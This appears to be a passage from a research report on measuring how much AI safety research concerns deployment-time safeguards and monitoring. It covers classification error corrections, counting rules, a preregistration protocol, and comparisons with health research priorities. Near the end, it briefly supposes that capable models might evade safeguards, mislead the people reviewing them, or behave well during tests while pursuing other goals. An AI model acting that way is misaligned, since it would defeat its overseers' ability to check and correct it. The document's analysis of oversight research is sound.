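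The 0.83 for topic groups is only weak evidence that the ratios of training to deployment work are reliable. Silva and Oduro grouped monitoring with interpretability, and safeguards with several kinds of evaluation, so two models could agree on the group and still disagree on the topic. The second-stage sample included 100 randomly chosen papers from the safety class. At the rates in the full data, about four of those would be confirmed papers on safeguards, and more likely than not none would be on monitoring. These checks therefore tested the monitoring and safeguards labels least, even though they are the most important ones for measuring deployment-time safety.

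### What human review settled

One of the two researchers then used titles and abstracts to review every disagreement that affected the main findings, a total of 131 labels on 124 papers. The researcher agreed with the study's model on 96 of them (73%). On whether safety or ethics was more than a side note, they agreed in 29 of 34 cases. This makes it more likely that the second model counted papers it should have left out than that the study dropped papers it should have kept.

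The first-stage screen did worse. In its 30 disputes, the reviewer sided with the study's model 12 times and with the second model 18 times. In all 18 errors, the study had kept a paper that the reviewer would have dropped, such as one on bias in the statistical sense. The instructions were meant to let in extra papers of this kind, and the second stage is meant to remove them.

A single reviewer's verdict is useful but limited evidence, especially when the reviewer helped write the definitions. A larger problem is that nobody reviewed the papers on which the two models agreed. Both models had the same instructions, so they could easily have made the same mistakes. If both had wrongly put the chatbot study under reliability, their agreement would have counted as a success.

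Silva and Oduro also compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who identified safety and ethics papers using 216 keywords followed by a language model. They matched 4,317 papers from conferences that both studies covered. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, Silva and Oduro's screen also classed 81% as ethics. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller called safety, it classed only 27% as safety, with 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics.

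Most of this disagreement is about what safety means. Roytburg and Miller's definition includes robustness, uncertainty and verification, which Silva and Oduro mostly treat as reliability. Some of the other disagreements were false matches, where a paper used safety vocabulary in a different technical sense. Silva and Oduro's screen kept 97% of the matched papers as either ethics or safety at FAccT, which specialises in fairness and accountability, and 37% at NeurIPS. The boundaries are hardest to draw at the large machine learning conferences, which supply most of the evidence about deployment-time safety.

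### When totals match and papers don't

Researchers have compared methods for sorting papers by UN goal more thoroughly than methods for sorting AI safety papers. Armitage and colleagues ran their own rules (the Bergen rules) and Elsevier's on the same database, for the same years, for six goals. The overlap, measured as the number of papers found by both sets of rules divided by the number found by either, was below 25% for every goal. A looser version of the Bergen rules raised the overlap to 56% for the health goal, but that still left over 900,000 papers that only one set of rules had found.

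Carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since both teams had checked their rules against the UN's official targets. Armitage and colleagues also read 30 of their own results for each goal and judged between 80 and 97% of them relevant. A list can contain mostly relevant papers and still omit most of those on another list. The choice of rules also changed which countries appeared to contribute most. For the goal on ocean life, nine countries changed places in the ranking.

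Leiden Madtrics' *Consensus and dissensus in ‘mappings’ of science for Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs)* puts the typical overlap between the two sets of rules at around 20 to 30%. It argues that the rules differ because people disagree about the goals themselves. An algorithm can't settle whether research on nuclear power should count towards clean energy, or whether every study of education should count towards "quality education".

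Purnell compared four methods for finding climate research from 2015 to 2019, and the results are the clearest warning for anyone comparing totals. Elsevier, STRINGS, the consultancy SIRIS Academic and the company behind the Dimensions database each built one of the methods.

| Method | Papers found | Overlap with STRINGS | Overlap with SIRIS | Overlap with Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 214,369 | 15.9% | 29.2% | 26.7% |
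| Dimensions | 205,190 | 13.4% | 18.7% | – |
| SIRIS | 177,154 | 20.0% | – | 18.7% |
| STRINGS | 166,528 | – | 20.0% | 13.4% |

No pair of methods shared even 30% of its papers, although the smallest total was over three-quarters of the largest. Differences between databases account for some of this, but STRINGS and SIRIS searched the same database. Their overlap was only 20%, even though their totals were within about 6% of each other.

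Better test data would not necessarily show which method is best. *Evaluating approaches to identifying research supporting the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals* (2022) tested ten methods on several sets of hand-labelled papers and text excerpts. It used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and sensitivity. Elsevier's method scored 73 on Elsevier's test set and 46 on one from Aurora, a network of European universities. Aurora's keyword rules scored 55 on Aurora's set and 37 on Elsevier's. Each method did best on examples that reflected its makers' understanding of the goals.

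Labels can also change over time. Turunen and Sandgren (2025), in *Comparing the SDG-classification systems of Dimensions, InCites and SciVal*, looked up the University of Helsinki's publications in three commercial systems that label papers by UN Sustainable Development Goal. Updates kept changing which papers counted. The systems also shared at most about half of the papers for any goal, and only a few percent for some. Turunen and Sandgren concluded that there was no responsible way to use the labels for evaluation.

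The same may be true of the AI counts. Silva and Oduro found a deployment-time share of 6.5%, and Ng and colleagues found 5 to 8%. These similar shares don't necessarily confirm each other, because they could rest on largely different research. Two lists of 100 papers each with an overlap of 20% have only 33 papers in common. Comparing the lists title by title, for the conferences and years they share, would show how far they agree.

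The comparison with the UN goals is limited because those goals are political aims, and almost any research might serve one of them indirectly. Whether a safeguard acts while people are using a system is a narrower question, so two careful teams should agree more often. The 81% match on ethics papers suggests that good agreement is possible when definitions are close. For a topic as broad as monitoring, though, teams would probably agree about as often as they did on the UN goals.

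### Choosing a method for deployment-time safety

Language models given written definitions are the best way to sort papers on this topic, mainly because the papers' vocabulary varies so much. Keyword rules would miss work like the chatbot study, citation clustering would scatter it across groups, and a trained classifier would need hundreds of labeled examples that nobody has yet collected. A written definition can also make the key distinction between a filter that screens live answers and a training method that makes the same answers less likely.

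The two-stage design should be revised so that the screen keeps any paper that might concern a system in use, whether the paper describes the work as safety, ethics, reliability or ordinary engineering. The second stage should then ask the model two separate questions: does the safeguard act while the system is in use, and does the evidence come from real use? The model should answer each with "yes", "no" or "unclear". The chatbot study gets a yes on both. A paper on a filter tested only on public datasets gets a yes only on the first, but it stays in the data, and anyone who prefers a narrower definition can exclude it. The model should have the full text for the second question, because abstracts often leave out where the data came from.

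The older methods are still useful. Keyword searches and citation clusters can find papers that the screen may have wrongly rejected. A classifier trained on several hundred hand-labelled papers could extend the count to millions of articles at low cost.

People still need to check the labels. At least two should work independently, without seeing the model's answers, and read papers the model rejected as well as those it kept. Relevant papers are so rare that a purely random sample of the rejects would contain almost none, so the reviewers should take extra papers from classes where mistakes are likely, such as the reliability class. They can then use the error rates they find to correct the count statistically. Publishing the definitions and the label for every paper would let another team measure the overlap with its own list, which the published totals alone do not allow.

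## Correcting a count for wrong labels and missing work

Anyone who knows how often a classifier makes mistakes can correct its count without knowing which papers it got wrong. This matters a great deal for deployment-time safety because the topic is small, so a few errors can make up most of its apparent share. The correction does not account for papers that the search never collected.

### How false positives inflate a small share

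The correction uses the classifier's sensitivity and its *specificity*, the fraction of off-topic papers that it correctly leaves out. Call the true share of on-topic papers θ and the observed share p. The marked papers consist of on-topic papers that the classifier found and off-topic papers that it marked by mistake:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

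θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) credits Levy and Kass with the same correction in 1970. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, which is statistically the same problem as sorting papers.

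Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 marks 160 of 2,000 safety papers (8%) as deployment-time work. If its specificity is 0.97, the true share is (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.77, or 6.5%. If its specificity is 0.93, the true share is 0.01 / 0.73, or 1.4%.

| | Specificity 0.97 | Specificity 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| On-topic papers in the collection | 130 | 27 |
| On-topic papers marked | 104 | 22 |
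| Off-topic papers marked by mistake | 56 | 138 |
| Total marked | 160 | 160 |
| True share | 6.5% | 1.4% |

The classifier with the lower specificity is wrong about six out of every seven papers it marks, even though the two classifiers sort 96% and 93% of all papers correctly.

Wrong labels can distort the count for a rare topic so much because off-topic papers far outnumber on-topic ones. With a true share of 6.5%, there are 14 off-topic papers for each on-topic paper, so a one-point change in specificity moves the estimate about 14 times as far as a one-point change in sensitivity. The same errors may hardly affect the estimate for a common category. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier with a specificity of 0.942 to look for security flaws in "skills", add-ons for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of them, and the correction raised this only to 26.5% because false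 alarms and missed flaws nearly cancelled out. With the same error rates, the correction would reduce an observed share of 8% to 2.9%.

If specificity in the example fell to 0.92, the corrected share would be zero, and below that it would be negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes this known weakness. A negative share usually means the error rates are wrong or were estimated from too few papers, so it isn't evidence that the topic is absent.

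False positives can distort a count more when the denominator is all of machine learning. Silva and Oduro found 142 papers on safeguards and monitoring among 69,290. A classifier that wrongly marked two in every thousand off-topic papers would produce about 139 even if it found no real ones. Their two-stage sorting makes that many errors unlikely, but they did not measure the specificity of these labels, and their confidence intervals leave out classification error.

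### Measuring the error rates by hand

Reviewers can estimate both error rates by reading some of the papers that the classifier marked and some that it didn't. In the example, suppose they read 100 of the 160 marked papers and 400 of the 1,840 unmarked ones, with these results:

| Classifier's label | All papers | Read by hand | Found to be on topic | Scaled up to all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
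| Marked | 160 | 100 | 65 | 104 |
| Unmarked | 1,840 | 400 | 6 | 28 |

Scaling up gives 132 on-topic papers, or 6.6% of the collection. The classifier found 104 of them, so its sensitivity is 79%. It wrongly marked 56 of the 1,868 off-topic papers as on-topic, so its specificity is 97%.

Without the scaling, the formula gives an impossible negative share. In the raw sample, the classifier marked 65 of 71 on-topic papers and left 394 of 429 off-topic ones unmarked, so both rates appear to be 92%. But the reviewers read most of the marked papers and only about a fifth of the unmarked ones, so the raw figures give false positives too much weight and missed papers too little.

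Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unmarked papers. Finding 6 in a sample of 400 is consistent with about 13 to 59 missed papers in the whole collection. This uncertainty grows with the size of the collection. Silva and Oduro's first stage rejected 60,916 papers, and their validation sample included only 200 of these, so each represented about 300 others. One overlooked deployment study among the 200 could have added hundreds to the estimate.

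When reviewers sample the same collection that they are counting, the scaled-up total is already the corrected count. The Rogan–Gladen formula is useful when a team wants to apply known error rates to another collection, such as next year's conferences. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the result:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

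Here n is the number of papers the machine sorted, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of off-topic and on-topic papers with hand labels. In the example, labeling 400 off-topic and 100 on-topic papers by hand gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 9%. With 100 off-topic and 400 on-topic papers, the interval widens to about 2 to 11%. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing up the labels, which gives about 4.5 off-topic papers for each on-topic one in this case.

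Error rates measured on one sample can safely be applied to other data only if they are the same there. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI peer review, uses 164 hand-labelled pairs to correct a language model's similarity judgements on 65,704 pairs, and acknowledges that the correction assumes constant error rates.

A change in the error rate can create a false trend. Suppose deployment-time work makes up 3% of safety papers in both 2020 and 2025, but specificity falls from 0.97 to 0.93 because papers of every kind now mention users and deployment. With a sensitivity of 0.80, the observed share would rise from 5.3% to 9.2%.

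In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a real case of this when he used language models to compare two other models' answers to biology questions. When he corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. He recommends checking sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each group (0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect). On this measure, one of his graders scored 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. For counts of papers, this means measuring error rates separately for each period and field, and for companies and universities if the count compares them.

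### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Newer methods label the whole collection by machine and use a small hand-labelled sample to remove the machine's bias. The simplest is *prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). To estimate a topic's share of the collection, it takes the share the machine assigns to that topic and subtracts the machine's average overcount in the hand-labelled sample.

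Suppose the machine marks 8% of the papers in a collection as relevant, and reviewers label 500 of the papers, chosen at random. The machine marks 44 of the 500 as relevant and the reviewers mark 36, so the machine overcounts by 1.6 percentage points. The corrected share is 8.0 − 1.6 = 6.4%. The human labels alone would have given 7.2%. The machine marked 8.8% of the sample but only 8% of the collection, so the sample contained slightly too many relevant papers.

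Poor machine labels can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. With 500 human labels, a very large collection and a specificity of 0.97, prediction-powered inference has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, compared with 2.2 points for the human labels alone. But with a specificity of 0.93 and a true share of 1.4%, its margin is 2.3 points, compared with 1.0 point for the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the machine labels less weight when they are less informative.

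*Design-based supervised learning*, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, lets reviewers read more of the papers where mistakes are likely. It first trains a model on the human labels to predict the right label for every paper. A paper that nobody read keeps its predicted value. A paper that a reviewer did read gets this one:

prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of being read

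If a paper had a 1 in 20 chance of being read, the prediction was 0.05, and the reviewer found it on topic, its value is 0.05 + 0.95 × 20 = 19.05. The value is this large because the paper also stands in for about 19 similar ones that nobody read. The average over the whole collection is an unbiased estimate of the share, even if the predictions are poor.

In its basic form, prediction-powered inference needs the hand-labelled papers to be a random sample of the collection. It also needs machine labels that don't depend on those papers, so a team can't use the same papers to improve its prompt and then to measure the errors. Design-based supervised learning needs every paper to have a known, nonzero chance of being read, which rules out checking only the marked papers or picking interesting ones by eye. Both methods treat the human labels as correct.

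Egami and colleagues tested methods for estimating shares on existing datasets, using 100 expert labels for each. In a set of about 500 texts, some containing misinformation, a language model labeled 78% correctly. When its labels were used without correction, the estimated share was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true value in fewer than 1% of trials. With design-based supervised learning, the average bias was close to zero and the interval contained the true value in 96% of trials. However, the typical error was only slightly smaller than with the expert labels alone (4.3 points instead of 5.0).

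*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a harder task, estimating how a label relates to other features of a text. Both became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Design-based supervised learning usually had the smaller error, but on one of the four datasets it did worse than using the expert labels alone, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. A few hundred human labels is therefore a sensible minimum, and more would be better for a topic as rare as monitoring.

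People mislabel papers too. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) propose having two people label every paper in the sample, then having an expert label a random subset that includes both agreements and disagreements, usually with a higher chance of selecting disagreements. In their experiments, this cut the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, as long as the other labels were informative. The method counts as "true" whatever label the expert would choose under the written rules, so it can't show whether those rules define deployment-time safety well.

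For a single count, design-based supervised learning is the best fit, because reviewers need to read extra papers from the groups likely to contain missed deployment studies. The Rogan–Gladen formula suits later updates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that the formula gives wider intervals than prediction-powered methods. But Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the topic's true share changes, as long as the error rates stay the same. Basic prediction-powered inference can become biased when the share changes.

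### Work that relabelling cannot recover

Even a perfect classifier would miss every paper outside the collection. Deployment-time safety papers are especially likely to be missed this way, because other fields have studied running systems for much longer than machine learning has. An analysis of attacks on live AI agents might appear at a security conference such as USENIX Security, and a study of how people respond to a chatbot's warnings might appear at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. Work on logs and failures suits software engineering conferences, and an audit of a clinical chatbot suits a medical journal.

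In Silva and Oduro's data, almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, while those at two specialist ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, are spread across governance, participation and accountability. Venues can differ this much even when they publish on the same broad subject, so safety papers at security or medical venues may not have the same mix of topics as those at NeurIPS.

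Researchers can calculate how many papers the missing venues would need to contain to change a conclusion. Silva and Oduro counted 398 papers on training and 142 on deployment, so the missing venues would need to hold 256 more deployment-time papers than training papers to close the gap. That seems possible across several large fields over six years, but nobody has counted. However, a count that includes medical journals measures what researchers in general study, and it can't show whether machine learning researchers neglect the topic. Researchers should therefore report results for each field as well as the total.

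Company research is harder to collect. Strauss and colleagues relied mainly on OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work, and found no Anthropic papers in it. They gathered Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites but left out system cards, the documents that companies publish about a new model's testing and safeguards. Their data also seem to lack the full record of a well-known OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. This hardly affects the number of papers, but including those citations would have raised OpenAI's citation total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters.

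No database includes work that companies never publish. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's public output between 2023 and 2024, and they suggest that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons. A fall in a company's papers on monitoring could therefore mean less work on monitoring or just stricter publication rules. Researchers should describe counts of papers as counts of *published* research. They can list system cards and technical reports separately, since one long report may contain as much deployment-time work as several papers.

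### Papers with several topics or several institutions

Some papers propose both a training method and a safeguard that acts during use, and the rule for counting them can change the result as much as classification errors can. Take 90 invented papers, of which 60 deal only with training, 10 only with deployment and 20 with both:

| Rule for the 20 papers on both topics | Training | Deployment | Ratio |
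|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as training | 80 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Split each one equally | 70 | 20 | 3.5 |
| Count them under both topics | 80 | 30 | 2.7 |
| Count them as deployment | 60 | 30 | 2.0 |

These ratios all describe the same papers, yet they cover much of the range found in the three counts from 2026. Silva and Oduro recorded a main topic and any secondary topic for each paper, but their published totals use only the main one. Counting a paper under both topics better measures how much research touches on deployment, while splitting it between them better measures how researchers divide their effort, though an equal split is only a guess.

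Papers from several institutions require a similar choice. *Whole counting* gives each institution full credit for a paper, while *fractional counting* gives it only its authors' share. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI and two at Stanford, whole counting gives each institution one paper and fractional counting gives each half a paper. In the data from Strauss and colleagues, universities lead companies in safety and reliability papers by 795 to 383 (2.1 to 1) with whole counting and by 438 to 255 (1.7 to 1) with fractional counting.

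Fractional counting is fairer for comparing institutions because it doesn't count joint papers twice, but the results still depend on how researchers treat authors with two employers. Strauss and colleagues gave each author one affiliation, choosing one of the eleven institutions in their study where possible, so an author who worked at both Stanford and a hospital counted entirely towards Stanford. How credit is divided among institutions doesn't affect a topic's share of a whole field, as long as each paper counts once in total.

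### A protocol for a new count

Preregistration means publishing the plan for a study before seeing its results. This makes it harder for a team to try many models and prompts and report only the one that gives a striking ratio. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that, across 37 labelling tasks, even the best group of models tested led to wrong scientific conclusions in 31% of cases. The paper recommends registering the model, prompt and settings in advance and reporting every combination tried.

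*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) provides a small precedent with its preregistered plan to check at least 30 alignment papers for five features, with two people coding each paper and a public log of any changes. In a pilot, Navaie coded ten papers alone and found that none cited independent verification of its main claim. The 95% interval for the share of papers that do is 0 to 28%. If none of 30 papers did, the upper limit would still be about 11%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 380 papers, again with none citing such verification.

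Another team could measure the share of deployment-time safety research as follows:

1. Write a codebook that defines deployment-time safety, training-time safety and pre-release testing, with examples of borderline papers. Code the timing of the safeguard and the source of the evidence separately. Try the codebook on about 50 papers, revise it, and keep those papers out of the later error checks.

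2. List the venues, years and types of document to include, grouped by field. Choose security, human–computer interaction, software engineering and medical venues before looking at how many relevant papers they contain.

3. Preregister the codebook, the venue list, the language model and its exact prompt, the sampling plan and the main ratio to be reported. Log every later change and the reason for it.

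4. Run the classifier on every paper and save all of its labels, including "unclear" and any secondary topics.

5. Draw a random sample for people to read, with a known chance of selection for every paper. Read a large fraction of the marked and unclear papers, a smaller fraction of unmarked papers on reliability or ethics, and a few hundred of the rest. Include enough papers from each field and period to estimate their error rates separately.

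6. Have two people label each sampled paper independently of the machine and of each other. Send the disagreements, and a random tenth of the agreements, to a third person who knows the field.

7. Correct the shares with design-based supervised learning, and give intervals that include classification error. Publish the sensitivity and specificity for each field and period, so that other teams can judge whether the error rates apply to new papers.

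8. Report the main ratio alongside the results under other reasonable definitions: with only papers that use evidence from real deployments, with scalable oversight counted as training, with papers on several topics counted once or split, and as a share of both safety research and all research. Release the label for every paper.

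## When a small share of research is too small

Machine learning researchers publish somewhere between 2 and 12 papers on training for each paper on deployment. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much good another paper of each kind would do. A topic's share of research isn't enough to tell, since that share could be too large at 5% or too small at 50%.

### The value of the last unit of effort

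The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked out the relevant test in 1879. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) explains his result that research does the most good overall when the last unit of effort spent on each problem yields the same benefit. In a passage available online as *§23. Economy of Research* (2004), Peirce proposed starting with the most rewarding study, continuing until it is no more rewarding than starting a second one, and then advancing both in step. This works because knowledge of a subject gains value more and more slowly as it becomes fuller, while the resources needed to add to it rise faster and faster. Peirce also noted that the theory assumes researchers want the truth, and that the economics "are entirely different" when they want personal distinction.

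A simple model shows what the test implies for a ratio of papers. Let x be the effort spent on training-time work and y the effort spent on deployment-time work, with a fixed total. Suppose their combined value is

V = a√x + b√y

The square roots mean that four times the effort produces twice the value. The numbers a and b set how valuable each kind of work is at equal effort. One more unit of training-time work adds about a/(2√x), and one more unit of deployment-time work adds about b/(2√y). The best split makes these equal, which gives

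x/y = (a/b)²

If training-time work is worth twice as much at equal effort, the best ratio is 4 to 1 and deployment-time work should get 20% of the total. A ratio of 10 to 1 is right only if training-time work is worth about 3.2 times as much (the square root of 10). If papers are a fair measure of effort, the three counts from 2026 have these implications:

| Training papers per deployment paper | Value of training-time work, relative to deployment-time work, that would justify the ratio |
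|---|---|
| 1.8 (conference tracker) | 1.3 times |
| 2.8 (Silva and Oduro) | 1.7 times |
| 8 to 12 (Ng and colleagues) | 2.8 to 3.5 times |

Someone who thinks training-time work is twice as valuable as deployment-time work should conclude from the first two counts that deployment gets slightly too much attention, but from the third that it gets too little.

The square root is a convenient assumption, and nobody has measured how value actually grows with effort for either kind of research. If value grew with the fourth root of effort, so that returns fell off faster, a 10 to 1 ratio would require training-time work to be 5.6 times as valuable. If value grew with effort to the power of three-quarters, it would need to be only 1.8 times as valuable.

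A poor split between training-time and deployment-time work may also reduce total value only slightly. Suppose training-time work is twice as valuable, and the ratio of training-time to deployment-time work is 10 to 1 instead of the ideal 4 to 1. The total value is only about 1% below the maximum. But the next unit of effort would do 58% more good in deployment than in training, so a funder with new money would still have a clear reason to choose deployment.

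The model also treats the two kinds of work as independent. Peirce pointed out that some kinds of knowledge replace each other and others are useful only together. A filter that reliably blocks instructions for making weapons reduces the value of training a model to refuse the same requests. But deployment studies can show trainers what to fix, as the study of Claude conversations did for companies that train on user approval, so neglecting such studies makes training research less valuable.

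### Reasons to think the share is too small

Some harms appear only when people use a system. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. General training can't teach a model every airline's current rules, and a general safety test wouldn't include them. Checking the chatbot's answer against the airline's policy before sending it to the customer could have caught the error.

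Strauss and colleagues give further reasons why laboratory results may not hold in deployment. Some effects on users develop only through repeated use, and outside developers who build on a company's model may not get the filters in the company's own app. Sidhu and colleagues add that automated monitors may miss harms spread thinly over many people, so no one learns of them unless the people affected complain.

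Silva and Oduro found very few safety papers with evidence from deployed systems, so the next few could be unusually valuable if returns diminish as Peirce supposed. They could also be unusually expensive, which would explain why they are rare even if no one has made a mistake.

A second argument is that knowledge about deployed systems often benefits other organisations far more than the one that pays for it. Suppose a retailer would have to spend $100,000 to find out how many chatbot conversations its staff must read each week to catch most errors. If the answer would save the retailer and 49 similar firms $10,000 each, the study is worth $500,000 in total but only $10,000 to the retailer, which has no commercial reason to do it. Publishing the result would also reveal the chatbot's mistakes to customers and their lawyers.

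Training research has the same problem to some degree, since competitors can copy a published method, but a company that finds a better method can sell a better model before others catch up. It gets nothing comparable to sell from measuring how often its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to expect companies to do too little deployment research, though it isn't enough to estimate how large the shortfall is.

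Incident records provide the most direct evidence, but hindsight can make that evidence look stronger than it is. Ng and colleagues reviewed public accounts of 52 AI system failures and judged that safeguards around the model could have prevented or limited nearly all of them. Anyone who already knows how a failure happened can usually think of a barrier that would have stopped it. This does not show whether the company would have chosen that barrier beforehand, or how many legitimate actions the barrier would also have blocked. Ng and colleagues also did not assess by the same standard how many of these failures better training would have prevented. They treat the incidents as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as proof of what caused each one.

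### Reasons to think the balance may be right

If a known safeguard would have prevented an incident, the company needed to install it, and another research paper might not have helped. Much deployment work may be engineering of this kind. Ng and colleagues examined the public documentation of 12 systems for running or testing AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Eleven of the 12 record what the agent's tools return and nine record changes to files, but only two require checkable evidence before accepting a task as finished. Developers evidently know how to collect the evidence, and Ng and colleagues say the main remaining work is defining what each type of task must produce, which they call a one-time engineering job.

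The reply is that knowing how to build a safeguard is different from knowing how well it works. Strauss and colleagues report little or no published research on how widely outside developers use safeguards or how well they implement them. Sidhu and colleagues describe an unsolved trade-off in monitoring, where a more sensitive monitor catches more incidents but produces more alerts than staff can check. Both are research questions with measurable answers. This reply justifies more studies of safeguards in real use, but it is a much weaker argument for inventing new filters and testing them on public datasets.

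Another argument for the present balance is that an improvement to a model reaches every user, while a filter that one bank builds protects only that bank's customers. When a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, every product built on it can benefit, including those of small firms with no safety staff.

But research on safeguards can spread too, through freely available tools such as Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails that any firm can put around a model. Improvements made in training also don't always last. Ng and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on about ten harmless examples substantially weakened a model's safety training. Wide reach is a good reason to give training-time work a higher value in the model above, but it would have to make that work about three times as valuable to justify a ratio of 10 to 1.

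External safeguards may also matter less as models become more capable. A more capable model might find a gap in its restrictions or mislead the person reviewing its actions. Today's filters would then soon stop being useful, whereas a model that training had made reliably safe would not try to get around them. Ng and colleagues answer that the same abilities would let a model behave well during tests while pursuing other goals. Developers would therefore need to check its actions after deployment to find out whether the training had worked.

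That answer shows that monitoring would still be useful, but not that it would still succeed. The dispute is about whether models will learn to evade safeguards faster than safeguards improve, and past incidents provide little evidence on this. Even someone who expects safeguards to fail eventually has reason to improve them for the systems people use now.

Of these three arguments, the one about engineering most weakens the claim of underinvestment, because the incident evidence partly supports it. The argument about reach is weaker because it concerns the average value of training research, while the test for underinvestment depends on what the next project would add.

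### How health researchers compare effort with need

Medical researchers have spent longer studying whether research goes where it is needed. They usually measure need in *disability-adjusted life years* (DALYs), which combine years of life lost to early death with years lived in poor health, weighted by severity. They then compare each disease's share of all DALYs with its share of papers or funding.

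The largest comparison, *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025), linked 8.6 million papers from 1999 to 2021 to 16 categories of disease. Research on cancer and neurological disorders was high relative to their burden, while research on heart disease and conditions of mothers and newborns was low. The overall mismatch between research and burden fell by about half between 1999 and 2019, which looks like a success for research policy.

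Schmallenbach and colleagues then recalculated the trend with each disease's share of research held at its 1999 level, so that only the burden changed. The mismatch fell just as much. When they instead held the burden constant and let research change, the mismatch didn't fall at all. The world's health needs had moved closer to the existing pattern of research, largely because infectious diseases declined. Research didn't follow changes in burden, even after a delay of up to ten years.

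COVID-19 was an exception. The category that includes it rose from 3% of disease research in 2019 to 12–14% in 2020 and 2021. Researchers can evidently change direction quickly when the need is obvious and money is available.

Studies of medical research funding by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) show similar inertia. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) compared funding for 46 diseases. Disease burden in 2019 accounted for 29% of the variation in that year's funding, while funding in 2008 accounted for 88%. Diseases whose burden had grown were barely more likely to have gained funding.

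The strength of the link between funding and disease burden depends heavily on the method. In *The persistence of very low correlations*, Carter and Gevorkian (2024) found that no measure of burden explained more than about 5% of the variation in 2019 funding across 26 conditions. They used plain percentages, which give the largest diseases great influence, while Ballreich and colleagues used logarithms, which reduce that influence. Carter and Gevorkian also left out HIV because its very high funding and low US burden distorted the results. A similar comparison for AI would need to include results from several methods, as should a count of papers.

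### Why burden does not fix the right share

A problem's share of research can reasonably be smaller than its share of harm, as eye disease shows. *Global Ophthalmology Research Output Relative to Disease Burden and National Income, 2011–2021* compares five conditions. Refractive disorders, such as short-sightedness, cause 45.4% of their combined burden but account for 23.2% of the papers. Glaucoma causes 5.2% of the burden and accounts for 30.6% of the papers. But glasses already correct most refractive disorders, so many of the people affected need an eye test and glasses more than new research, while doctors cannot restore sight lost to glaucoma. Similarly, an AI incident that a known safeguard would have stopped shows a need to use that safeguard more than a need for new research.

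NIH's *Setting Research Priorities at the National Institutes of Health* argues against dividing research money by disease burden. Extra spending on a disease is wasteful if there are too few promising ideas or too few qualified people to pursue them. Research on one disease also often helps with another. For example, Carter and Gevorkian note that HIV research helped lead to treatments for hepatitis C. NIH concludes that no disease has a "right" share of the budget.

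Whether a share is too small also depends on how harm is measured. *Criteria for Priority Setting*, a chapter of a 1998 US Institute of Medicine report, explains that allocating funds by deaths would neglect arthritis and mental illness, while allocating them by economic cost would neglect sudden infant death. It also says that NIH should take account of what others already fund and should not pay for research that industry would support anyway. A public funder of AI research should therefore look at companies' unpublished work on safeguards as well as at conference papers.

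By Peirce's test, matching each disease's share of research to its share of the burden is ideal only under special conditions, such as when progress is equally easy on every disease and value grows with the logarithm of effort. If value instead grows with the square root of effort, a disease with twice the burden should get four times the research.

These objections can also become excuses. Ballreich and colleagues doubt that scientific opportunity explains the stability of NIH funding, because the most promising diseases to study are unlikely to have stayed the same for a decade or more. They think the more likely reason is that researchers and officials have built their careers around particular diseases. A comparison with burden can show when a field has stopped responding to change, though it can't establish the right share.

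### What a measure of need for AI would require

A count of AI incidents is an obvious but imperfect substitute for disease burden. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses data from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which sorts 1,498 incidents by type of harm. Malicious use accounts for 567, failures and limitations of AI systems for 314, and problems in how people interact with AI for only 42. The last group includes overreliance on AI, which develops slowly and seldom makes the news, so the group's low count may not mean a low burden. The tracker also includes severity ratings, but only on a ranked scale. A harm rated 4 is worse than one rated 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the ratings cannot be added up like DALYs.

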